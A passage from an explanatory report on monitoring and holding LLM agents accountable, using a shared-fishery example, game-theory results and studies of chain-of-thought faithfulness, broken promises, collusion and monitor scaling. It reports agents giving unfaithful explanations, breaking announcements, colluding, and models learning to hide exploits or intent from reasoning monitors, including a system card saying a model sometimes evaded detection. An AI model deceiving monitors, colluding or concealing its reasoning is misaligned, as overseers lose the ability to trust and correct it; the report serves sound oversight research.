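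If the operator believed exact figures, an agent that needed 5 tons would claim 6. The agent can credibly convey only whether it needs more or less than 3 tons. The operator then grants the middle of the range, which is 1.5 tons for a low claim and 6.5 for a high one. An agent that needs exactly 3 tons wants 4, so both grants are 2.5 tons away from what it wants and it has no reason to prefer either claim. Agents that need less do better with the low claim, and those that need more with the high one.

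| Excess the agent wants | Ranges it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.1 tons | 7 |
| 1 ton | 2 |
| 2.5 tons or more | 1, so its message carries no information |

An explanation that the monitor cannot verify is least informative when the agent has the most to gain from misleading the monitor. A cooperative agent with a faulty gauge wants the same outcome as the operator and can report the fault, but a defecting agent would send the same report.

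Explanations are more informative when agents can be asked for evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another branch of the theory, which assumes that information is verifiable, so a sender can withhold it but not lie about it. If the monitor knows that B has a log of its gauge readings and could not have altered it, then B's refusal to show the log counts against its story about a faulty gauge, because an innocent agent has every reason to show it. This inference fails if B might have lost the log, so the operator should have the platform keep it.

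When evidence is incomplete, a penalty for false explanations can help deter them. Suppose B gains 4 tons if a false excuse succeeds. If the monitor audits a quarter of all explanations and an audit exposes 80% of false ones, B has a 20% chance of being exposed, so the penalty must exceed 20 tons to deter it. If audits also wrongly reject 5% of the true explanations they check, an honest agent facing a 20-ton penalty loses an average of 0.25 tons each time it has to explain itself.

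### Reports that check one another

Explanations can also be checked against what other agents observed. Economists first studied this for firms that suspect each other of secretly cutting prices. Each firm sees only its own sales, which also fall when demand is weak, so one firm may suspect a price cut when the others don't. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) constructed equilibria in which such firms voluntarily report what they observed, and proved folk theorems for this setting.

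Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, points out that a player may have no reason to report honestly if doing so would trigger a sanction that also hurts it. For example, an agent that sees a neighbour overfish may keep quiet if its report would close the lake to everyone. With at least three players, a deviation may be detectable without reports from all of them, and Compte proves a version of the folk theorem for this case. He also finds that players can deter deviations with smaller losses by delaying their reports, which has a similar effect to the batch review of evidence discussed earlier.

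Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, show how messages can help to detect a deviation even when nobody can verify them individually. In their equilibrium, the players compare their reports. This relies on the players' observations agreeing more closely when everyone cooperates than when someone deviates.

For example, two agents that have agreed to limit their fishing each read a gauge at their own end of a lake. Each gauge is equally likely to read high or low whether or not anyone overfishes, so a single reading isn't evidence of overfishing. But the two readings match 90% of the time if both agents keep the agreement and only 60% of the time if either overfishes, so frequent mismatches are evidence. An overfisher can't hide the mismatches by lying, because it doesn't know what the other agent saw. Its report matches the other agent's 60% of the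 time if it reports its true reading, and only 40% of the time if it reports the opposite. Agents that keep the agreement still mismatch in 10% of rounds, so one mismatch doesn't justify a severe penalty.

Whether comparing agents' reports helps depends on how their observations are related. Awaya and Krishna give an example in which a deviation makes the players' signals agree more closely, and communication doesn't help. Two agents could also make the comparison fail by coordinating their reports.

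Comparing agents' accounts may not reveal which agent deviated. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, considers players who interact only with their neighbours on a network and see only their own payoffs. Even with free communication, a folk theorem holds only if no two players have the same neighbours. Otherwise, both players' actions affect the same neighbours, who may be unable to tell which of the two deviated.

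Cooperation doesn't always require communication. Sugaya (2011) proves in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that the folk theorem generally holds without communication if each player can receive enough different signals. But folk theorems describe very patient players. Awaya and Krishna identify conditions under which players with a fixed level of patience can achieve more by communicating than in any equilibrium without communication.

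### When to ask and what to ask for

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what a software agent would need to explain its actions and demand explanations from others. Drawing on research into human institutions, they divide the process into three phases. In the information phase, the agent describes what it did. In the debating phase, the party that requested the explanation asks further questions, and the agent defends its choice. In the judgment phase, that party decides whether the agent acted properly and what should follow.

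An account of someone's conduct can be judged by whether it persuades or by whether it is accurate. Officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year, and succeeded if they persuaded it. State auditors instead checked financial accounts for truth and accuracy against clear standards. Language models are good at writing persuasive text, so a monitor should demand explanations closer to the kind that auditors could check.

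The timing of the question affects how much the answer is worth:

| When the agent explains | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | The agent can't fit its story to later events, and the monitor can stop a harmful plan | Delays every round and reveals plans |
| After every action | Doesn't delay the action | The agent can fit its story to the published catches |
| Only after an alarm | Produces few explanations to read | The agent can fit its story to the evidence and may know that it is under suspicion |

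An operator can combine these by having each agent file a short sealed statement of its reasons before it acts. The platform timestamps the statement, and the monitor opens it only after an alarm or for a random audit. The agent then commits to a reason before it knows what the monitor will find, and nobody has to read every statement. A sealed statement can't stop a sudden deviation, so the platform still needs a hard limit on catches.

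The monitor also needs a threshold for asking an agent to explain itself. Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with a taxi driver who estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes. The passenger can't reasonably demand an explanation if it takes 25. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late, the passenger has to decide whether asking is worth the trouble, which may depend on whether the delay caused a missed flight. In the fishery, the monitor might ignore an extra half ton taken from a full lake but ask about the same amount when the stock is low.

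Each explanation should contain four items:

1. **The state the agent observed**, including the stock, the recent catches and any messages it relied on.
2. **The rule it applied**, quoted from the agreed policy, and the calculation that led to the catch.
3. **A prediction**, such as what it will take next round if nothing changes.
4. **What would have changed its choice**, stated as a specific fact.

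An explanation such as "I acted to protect the group" meets none of these requirements. The agent's prediction and its statement of what would have changed its choice are the most useful for catching a false explanation, because the agent can't simply copy them from the published record.

Later checks are possible only if the platform saves more than the action. Cranefield and Oren's list includes the state of the world at each decision, the options the agent considered, its justification for the one it took, and the results it observed. A message checker like the one Engelmann and colleagues built could also confirm that an explanation arrived on time and contained all four items, but not that it was true.

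Some agents will blame chance, which Cranefield and Oren warn could become an easy excuse. They suggest judging such claims against accepted levels of risk. For example, a city may defend storm drains built for the heaviest rain expected once in 20 years, even if a rarer storm floods them. In the fishery, the accepted level of risk is the agreed accident rate. The compliance test should still count every overcatch that an agent attributes to an accident, so that a run of them raises an alarm.

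### Checking B's explanation

Before round 6, B filed this statement: "The stock is 100 tons, and A took 12 last round. The policy lets me match that once, so I will take 12 this round and 8 next round. If A had taken 8, I would have taken 8 too."

The monitor starts with the logs because they are the easiest to check. It confirms the stock and A's catch, and finds that both figures reached B before it chose. The policy does contain the rule, and B was in good standing. The gauge was working, so a false reading did not cause B to overfish.

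Next, the monitor asks the other agents. A admits that it took 12 tons. E reports that its boat broke down in round 6 and that it hadn't offered B any quota, and the message log contains no such offer. That rules out a transfer, so B either retaliated or would have taken 12 tons anyway.

To tell these apart, the operator restores a copy of B from just before the choice and changes A's catch in round 5 to 8 tons. The operator also has to edit any messages that mention the overcatch, since the copy could otherwise notice the contradiction. Everything else stays the same. If B's statement is true, the copy should now take 8 tons.

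Language models don't always make the same choice twice, so one rerun isn't conclusive. Suppose a retaliating agent would take 12 tons in 10% of the altered reruns, and a defector in 90%. Each rerun with a 12-ton catch then multiplies the odds of defection over retaliation by nine, and three in a row multiply them by 729. The operator should also repeat the original situation several times, because the comparison is meaningless if the copy doesn't usually take 12 tons there.

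In this example, the copy takes 12 tons in 18 of 20 reruns of the original situation and in 17 of 20 reruns of the altered one. A's overcatch made almost no difference, so B's stated reason probably didn't produce its choice. That doesn't prove that B meant to deceive anyone, because a language model can give a wrong account of its own decision. How often this happens has to be measured. B may also have misunderstood its quota, which the operator can test by restating the quota in more reruns.

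B's catch in round 6 was within the agreement. The policy allowed any agent in good standing to match A, whatever its motive, so the monitor has no grounds to penalise B for that round. The reruns are useful for predicting what B will do when it has no such excuse. In round 7, B takes 12 tons again although everyone else has kept to their quotas. No rule permits this catch, so B has deviated from the agreement, and its own prediction was wrong.

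A monitor needs only the logs and the policy to decide whether an action was justified. Finding out what caused the action requires reruns, which only an operator who can copy the agent can do. When another company owns the agent, the monitor may have to rely on logs, witnesses and failed predictions. Reruns can also mislead if the agent recognises them, as can the saved-state test described earlier.

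### What explanations cost

If an agent takes one round to explain its actions and the reruns to check its explanation take another, the verdict may come too late for a lake that can fail in the third round. The platform may therefore have to hold the agent to its quota while the monitor investigates.

Detailed logs can also expose private information. Cranefield and Oren note that an agent may work on tasks for several parties at once. A complete record of one decision could then reveal another client's affairs. The operator can limit this by asking only for the facts the agent says it used, but the agent could then leave out the fact that mattered most.

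An agent can reveal its strategy when it states what would have changed its choice. If B states that it retaliates only against overcatches of 4 tons or more, the others learn that they can take 3.9 extra tons without B retaliating. If all five agents did this, they would take 59.5 tons from a full lake that can replace only 50.

But keeping B's reasons secret could lead C to treat a justified match as an overcatch. To avoid both problems, the monitor can keep the explanation private and publish only its verdict. All agents then share one record of who is in good standing, which the leading eight norms need in order to work. A wrong verdict would still harm the agent it was about, but it wouldn't cause the others to disagree about that agent. Private explanations are also safer if the agents might collude, since the firms in Kandori and Matsushima's model used shared reports to keep prices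 high.

The remedies that follow an explanation have drawbacks. Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with a fictional earthquake in which a robot delivers medical supplies hours late. The robot explains that it made way for a rescue robot and then hit an obstacle missing from its map. It hadn't requested a new map because its map was only two hours old, and its rules required it to wait until the map was at least a day old. Because the robot followed its instructions, the operator changes the rule instead of penalising the robot.

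The operator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. A few days later, several of them stop working. A second inquiry finds that the operator hadn't consulted a maintenance technician, and adds a rule requiring such consultation. Cranefield and Oren warn that inquiries can add layers of bureaucracy in this way, and recommend finding ways to apply each remedy only to the agents that need it.

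## How far the explanations can be trusted

An explanation is plausible if it fits the known facts and would convince a reader, and faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the action. Agent B's explanation of its 12-ton catch was plausible, and it was accurate about the stock, the rule and A's catch. But the reruns suggested that A's catch wasn't the real reason, so the explanation was probably unfaithful, which nobody could have seen just by reading it.

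An agent's explanation to the monitor is an answer to a question, so it is under pressure to satisfy the reader. Many language models also produce a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before they act. Developers train these reasoning models mainly on whether the final result is right, so the chain of thought is under less pressure to look good, but it can still leave out factors that influenced the agent's action.

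### Testing whether a model reports what influenced it

The usual way to test an explanation is to change one consideration, see whether the model's choice changes with it, and then check whether the rationale mentions that consideration. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

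| Hint | Influenced answers | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

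Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. The two types of hint that models acknowledged least often are the most relevant to groups of agents, because an agent in a group constantly sees its own earlier choices and what others believe.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the six kinds of hint in 2025 and found lower rates, which Young gives as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young left one kind of hint, a reordering of the options, out of this comparison. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes the 25% as a low point for some hint types, so it may not be an average.

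DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. When Young replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge with a keyword search backed by three other models, the acknowledgement rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3% on the same responses. An operator can therefore use these percentages to compare models within one test, but not to predict how often a particular agent will be candid about its catch.

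Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, and the prompt had asked the models to select an answer, not to list their influences, so some of the gap may be because the answers were brief. Even so, a monitor that can read only what an agent writes for others is likely to miss much of what the chain of thought contains.

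*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it, which it then writes out. Researchers can also test faithfulness by editing the reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect depended heavily on the task.

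### Measuring what a monitor can detect

A rationale doesn't have to be complete to be useful. The monitorability of an agent's reasoning is how well a monitor can use it to detect a property of the agent's behaviour. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed three tests of this in December 2025, which *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) summarises. Applied to the fishery, they would look like this:

- **Intervention test.** The operator changes A's catch from 12 tons to 8. Can a monitor tell from B's reasoning whether the change affected B?
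- **Process test.** B takes the correct amount. Can a monitor find a valid calculation of the quota in its reasoning?
- **Outcome test.** The operator labels each catch as within the policy or above it. Can a monitor that reads the reasoning detect the overcatches?

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) takes one score for such tests from Guan and colleagues. The score is the share of real cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of overcatches and clears 95% of proper catches scores 0.76, while one that flags everything scores zero.

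Guan and colleagues also compared monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Catches in the fishery are public, so reading the reasoning is worthwhile only if it reveals an overcatch in advance or helps explain one.

### Rationales in repeated games

Most of these tests use exam questions or coding tasks. The largest collection of rationales from a cooperation game comes from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025). In that study, small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). The models wrote a short rationale before every move, 31,949 in all. Two of these models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, then labelled a tenth of the rationales for whether they mentioned how long the match might last and whether they discussed the opponent's strategy.

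Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that writing the rationale is how the models reach their decisions. Part of their evidence is that the rationales correlate with the moves. When an opponent had just defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time if their rationale discussed the opponent's strategy, and never if it didn't. This makes the rationale useful for predicting a move, but doesn't show that it caused the move, because the opponent's record could have shaped both.

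A mistake by Gemini 2.5 Flash is better evidence that a model's stated reasoning can lead to its choice. The model cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves in a tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. In the only coded case where it mentioned the length of the match and still cooperated, it had calculated an expected length of 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Four rounds would correspond to a discount factor of 0.75, well above the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation with these payoffs, while the true value was 0.25. Cooperating made sense only with the wrong number, as one would expect if the calculation led to the choice. But the model could also have already been likely to cooperate and produced a number to match. Correcting the number in the text and letting the model continue would help to separate these explanations, but Payne and Alloui-Cros relied on correlations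 and examples.

GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves in the same tournament. One of its rationales mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end, then gave as the reason for cooperating that it could build trust. The model cooperated in all ten coded cases, although only three of the rationales mentioned the length of the match. A rationale can therefore include a consideration that has no effect on the choice. Hint tests look only for influences that the rationale leaves out, so they don't measure this error.

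*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) changed the rules of a game to see how the agents' explanations changed. When the game had a known end after ten periods, the agents began to mention it in their private reasoning. When agents could send messages, GPT-5 mini justified cooperating by citing its partner's earlier signal. The agents noticed these changes, but noticing a rule is easier than reporting every motive.

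*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses a format that monitors could copy. In each round of a public-goods game, agents write their reasoning, predict the others' average contribution, and choose their own. A separate prediction helps distinguish greed from fear. An agent that takes 12 tons because it expects everyone else to do so should predict high catches for the others.

### Promises compared with actions

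Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, compared what nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, announced they would do with what they did. In one of the six games, a small fishery, each agent took between 0 and 5 fish. If the total exceeded three fish per agent, the lake collapsed and nobody got anything. The model saw everyone's announcements, including its own, and then chose privately.

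Across all games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate was 66.7% for GPT-5-mini and 29.4% for Qwen3-30B. But many broken announcements were harmless. If five agents each announce 2 fish, one of them can take 5 without collapsing the lake, because the total is 13 and the limit is 15. The models broke their announcements 73% of the time on average when an agent could gain from it without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. In the fishery, agents also often took fewer fish than announced to keep the lake from collapsing. A monitor that treats every broken announcement as a defection would flag these cases too.

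GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements for signs that the agent knew it was breaking its word. For most models, the reasoning behind most of their broken announcements showed little or no sign of this. A monitor that compares the announcement with the catch would find all of these cases, which a monitor looking for an intention to deceive would miss.

The 56.6% figure probably overstates how often agents would break their own promises in a lasting relationship. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves, limited each game to a single round, and instructed the model to maximise its payout. They also asked for only "brief reasoning", which may have left the model little room to mention the announcement.

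A decision stated in the same response as the action is far more reliable. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models played poker and wrote their decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted this line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang instead used a program to extract the decision from free text, the apparent contradiction rates were 26.4% and 22.0%, mostly because the program mistook options the model had rejected for its decision. Operators should therefore have agents enter their planned catch in a fixed field.

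Wang found more contradictions between the reasoning and the decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning, calculated the chance it needed to justify staying in, and restated the rule for when to raise. In one hand, it put these chances at 42% and 16.7%. The rule required a raise, but the model only called, because the hand seemed weak. In 218 decisions, its choice contradicted the rule it had stated despite reasonable estimates, and 99.5% of these errors were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. In the fishery, a monitor can find such contradictions by recalculating the quota from the figures in the rationale, without rerunning the agent. They may be errors rather than signs of bad faith.

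*From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from a game in which agents exchanged messages. Gemini promised to cooperate and did so. Claude proposed cooperating and then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another match, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, so it may have misunderstood which option was which.

Agents can also make promises they are unable to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that fail because of how an operator set up the agent. If B promises to return to 8 tons but nothing carries the promise over to the next round, B may break it without having changed its intention. The operator should check the agent's memory before drawing conclusions about its honesty.

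A general assurance is even weaker evidence than a specific promise. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested compliance with instructions rather than cooperation. Agents in every run expressed a strong commitment to comply, but under pressure they still broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. A monitor cannot use an assurance to tell honest agents from dishonest ones if both give it.

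### When explanations affect rewards

If an operator penalises an agent whenever its reasoning mentions wanting more than its share of fish, the agent can avoid the penalty by catching less or by leaving out the remark. Training reinforces whichever is easier. In an invented example, an agent overfishes 100 times before training and makes such a remark in 60 of those cases. After training, it overfishes 90 times and makes the remark 5 times. The number of remarks the monitor counts has fallen by 92%, but overfishing has fallen by only 10%.

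*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers made a chain-of-thought monitor part of the reward. Models could then keep exploiting flaws in their tasks without revealing it in their reasoning. The paper also cites evidence that training only on a model's outputs can make its reasoning less revealing. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), mistakes in the reward and accidental leaks of the reasoning into the grading can also have this effect.

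Rewarding models only for results doesn't make their reasoning candid. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. Young reports that the models learned to use the hints but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

Even without training a model, an operator can create similar pressure by repeatedly choosing the model or prompt that gives the most reassuring explanations. An agent that remembers being penalised for a frank admission may also stop making them. Penalties should therefore depend on catches, or on explanations that the logs prove false, and never on how an explanation reads. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which scores how readable and complete reasoning is, advises against training on its scores for the same reason.

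*Learning to Be Monitored* tries to train models to disclose in their reasoning what influenced them. Its methods rely on changes the researchers make to a model's input, so they know which influence the reasoning should disclose. A model trained this way would still need testing on influences that nobody deliberately introduced.

### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that monitors should read chains of thought despite these gaps, mainly because models need to write out their reasoning to do some tasks. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a harmful plan needs that much reasoning, some of that reasoning has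 to pass through the text. On easier tasks, models often write down their intentions anyway, including remarks such as "Let's hack".

In the fishery, an agent needs hardly any reasoning to decide to take 25 tons instead of 10, so its chain of thought may not reveal the decision. Deceiving the other agents for several rounds while tracking what each one believes is harder and more likely to leave written traces. Reading the reasoning is therefore most promising for detecting patient, deceptive defectors, who take longer to identify from the size of their catches alone.

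This isn't certain even for hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the written part of the reasoning may look harmless while the rest is hidden, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this kind. Trust in the explanations also depends on models continuing to reason in ordinary language, without training that rewards them for how their reasoning looks. Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning or new model designs could mean these conditions no longer hold.

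In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could also sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to. OpenAI says its concerns are based largely on such adversarial tests, but the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability in the standard evaluations. According to the news site The Stack, the system card calls the decrease "substantial".

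Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning doesn't take place in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues, criticised the original report of this design for causing undue alarm.

OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flags depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, lower monitorability makes the count harder to interpret. An operator who switches a fishery's agents to a new model should check whether overcatches have fallen along with the flags.

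### What weight a rationale can bear

The more often a defector's reasoning would reveal its real motive, the more a harmless-looking rationale should reassure a monitor. Suppose the monitor initially gives B a 20% chance of being a defector, and an honest agent's reasoning looks incriminating 2% of the time. The left column of the next table uses rates close to the highest, average and lowest in Young's study, followed by the two lowest from Chen and colleagues. These rates come from exam questions and reward experiments, so the table illustrates the logic and isn't an estimate for fishing agents.

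| How often a defector's reasoning reveals its motive | Chance that B is a defector if its reasoning looks harmless | Chance that B is a defector if its reasoning looks incriminating |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 92% |
| 70% | 7% | 90% |
| 40% | 13% | 83% |
| 25% | 16% | 76% |
| 2% | 20% | 20% |

An incriminating rationale is a strong lead over most of this range, even when defectors seldom write one. The monitor should still check it against logs and reruns, because the figures depend on honest agents rarely writing such rationales. If honest agents wrote them 10% of the time instead of 2%, the chance in the 25% row that the agent is a defector would drop from 76% to 38%.

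An agent's harmless explanation is good evidence of innocence only if the operator has measured how often the model discloses its real motives in that kind of task and found the rate to be high. An explanation written for the monitor deserves less trust than a chain of thought, since it can leave out motives that the reasoning contains. The monitor should clear an agent using its logs, the other agents' accounts and its behaviour in reruns, because checking these doesn't require trusting the agent.

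A monitor can rely on a rationale most when treating it as a commitment, because it can compare the predicted catch with the real one without knowing whether the stated motive was true. Suppose honest agents miss their own predictions in 5% of rounds and defectors in 50%. Each missed prediction multiplies the monitor's money by 10 in the earlier betting test, so two in a row reach the alarm threshold of 100. A defector can avoid missing its predictions by entering its real plan, but a platform that compares the entry with the quota can then block the overcatch before it happens.

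## How monitoring scales with the number of agents and their interactions

An operator can easily log, question and rerun five fishing agents. With a thousand agents, a monitor needs more evidence to raise a reliable alarm, more computation to process its observations, more time to read what the agents write, and more work to identify which agent caused a harm. These requirements grow at very different rates. The evidence needed hardly grows, provided the monitor has a separate record for every agent.

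### Evidence from individual records and from totals

Suppose an honest agent's catch varies around its quota with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 ton, and one agent takes 2 tons too much (d) in every round. If catches follow a normal distribution, one round provides d²/2σ² of evidence on average. The betting test described earlier then raises an alarm after about

2σ² log(b)/d²

rounds, where b is the threshold. This is an approximation. It ignores overshoot, and Gauthier and colleagues proved their bound on detection time only for agents with finitely many possible actions.

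At α = 0.05, the threshold for individual records rises from 100 for five agents to 20,000 for a thousand, but detection time depends only on the threshold's logarithm. A monitor that sees only the total catch runs a single test with a threshold of 20. Detection is difficult for this monitor because the variance of the total catch for n agents is n times that of one agent's catch.

| Agents | Rounds to an alarm, individual records | Rounds to an alarm, total catch only | Round in which the lake cannot meet demand |
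|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 150 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1,498 | 13 |

The last column assumes that the lake has 20 tons of fish per agent and that each agent has a fixed quota of 10 tons. It ignores variation in honest agents' catches. A monitor with individual records detects overfishing before the collapse at every group size, but one with only the total detects it too late, even with five agents.

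In the largest lake, honest errors total about 32 tons in a typical round, compared with the deviator's 2 tons. Fixed quotas would therefore fail there even if nobody defected, which is another reason to set quotas according to the current stock.

Testing the total can detect small excesses spread across many agents faster than testing each agent separately. If all thousand agents each take 0.1 tons too much, the total rises by 100 tons, and a test of the total raises an alarm within about a round, while the individual tests would need almost 2,000 rounds. A monitor can run both kinds of test by splitting the permitted false-alarm rate equally between them, which delays the individual tests by only about a third of a round.

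### Harm that arises between agents

A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and the number of possible groups has 302 digits. Some harm can be detected only by monitoring pairs or groups. Suppose five agents fish a lake that has enough spare fish for one overcatch a round but not two, and honest agents exceed their quota by accident in 5% of rounds. If two of the agents overfish only in the same 5% of rounds, each passes its own test because it overfishes no more often than an honest agent. But their overcatches coincide in 5% of rounds, compared with 0.25% if they were independent.

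A test of the pair can detect this, because each coincidence multiplies the monitor's money by 20. If the monitor tests all ten pairs among five agents, the alarm takes about 27 rounds on average. Testing all 499,500 pairs among a thousand agents requires more evidence, which raises the average to about 81 rounds. That delay is still manageable, but the monitor has to update about 500 times as many tests as it would if it tested each agent separately.

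No computer could test every possible group. Even if one could, the logarithm of the threshold would be about 696, so a joint deviation as conspicuous as the 2-ton overcatch would take about 350 rounds to detect. The operator therefore has to choose which groups to test, and the record of who communicates with whom is a sensible guide. If each agent exchanges messages with ten others, there are only 5,000 links to monitor. This approach would miss agents that coordinate without exchanging messages.

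*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of groups of language-model agents and collects other cases in which agents that are safe alone fail together. For example, harmless fragments of a prompt can become harmful when combined, and truthful reports can steer a group towards a false belief. Most of this work concerns deliberate attacks, so it gives little idea of how often self-interested agents cause such harm without an attacker.

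An operator can test whether the interaction between agents contributed to a harm by removing the connection between them and rerunning the task. If the harm stays the same, the interaction did not cause it. If the harm shrinks, the interaction amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination of agents created it. This test doesn't work for collusion, which cannot exist without a relationship between the agents.

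### How much information cooperation needs

More computing power cannot make up for a signal that contains too little information about each agent. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) worked out how much information a large group needs to cooperate. They measure information by channel capacity, C, the most that one round's signal can reduce uncertainty about what the agents did. A gauge with 101 possible readings provides at most 6.7 bits a round, however many agents fish in the lake.

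Their main result compares the discount rate, 1 − δ, with C/N, the information available per agent in a group of N. If

(1 − δ)N/C

is large, cooperation is impossible. In every Nash equilibrium, the agents then act roughly as if each round were the only one, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that nearly all of them defect. Since 1/(1 − δ) is the expected number of rounds, the condition concerns how much the signals can reveal about each agent over the whole relationship.

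The proof assumes that payoffs stay within a fixed range and that each agent has its own independent noise, such as a small chance of defecting by accident. The noise is essential because, without it, a group of any size could sustain cooperation by seeing a single bit per round that shows whether everyone cooperated, since any defection would always change the bit. If each agent defects by accident in 5% of rounds, five agents still have a 77% chance of a round without a defection. A thousand agents will practically never have such a round, so they learn nothing about any individual from the bit.

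The gauge can provide less information per agent as the group grows. With δ = 0.95, a relationship lasts 20 rounds on average. In that time, the gauge can provide up to 27 bits per agent for five agents, but only 0.13 for a thousand. The thousand agents would have to expect 4,000 rounds together to get 27 bits each. Keeping a separate record for each agent avoids this problem, because the total information then grows with the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the ratings on eBay and Airbnb as examples.

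The operator doesn't have to inspect every record in every round. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider random auditing, in which each agent's outcome becomes public with some fixed probability, independently of the others. They prove a folk theorem for patient agents if (1 − δ)N log(N)/C is close to zero, which is the earlier condition with an added factor of log N. The number of audits an agent can expect during the relationship therefore has to be large compared with log N, which is about 7 for a thousand agents. If the operator audits 10% of the agents each round, an agent that expects 1,000 rounds can expect 100 audits, while one that expects 20 rounds can expect only two. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give the exact number of audits needed.

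The impossibility result also concerns the average agent, so it doesn't rule out cooperation when only a few agents are tempted to deviate. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a single seller chooses a product's quality and many buyers decide whether to buy it. Only the seller can gain by cheating, so watching the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. A designer should therefore work out which agents could gain by deviating before paying to keep records on all of them.

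### Why large groups need individual penalties

Punishing everyone after a bad outcome works even worse in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that collective punishment can sustain cooperation only if the expected length of the relationship grows exponentially with the number of agents, and more precise monitoring doesn't help.

Suppose each of a thousand agents earns 3 points a round by complying, could gain 2 more by overfishing, and exceeds its quota by accident in 5% of rounds. The operator punishes the whole group whenever at least 64 agents exceed their quotas. When everyone is honest, this happens in about 2.8% of rounds, and one agent's choice to overfish raises that chance by only about 1 percentage point. Deterring that agent would take a penalty of about 210 points for every member of the group, so honest agents would lose 6 points a round on average, twice what they earn.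 A higher trigger would make mistaken punishments rarer, but one agent's overfishing would also raise the chance of punishment by less, so the penalty would have to be larger still.

If the operator instead penalises each agent for its own overcatches, a penalty of 2.1 points is enough. An honest agent then loses about 0.1 points a round, whatever the size of the group.

Large cartels appear to work this way. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organises more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales, and a producer who breaks its rules can be fined, lose syrup and eventually lose the farm. Members seem to comply because of these penalties rather than for fear of starting a price war.

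### Checking thousands of agents for disagreement

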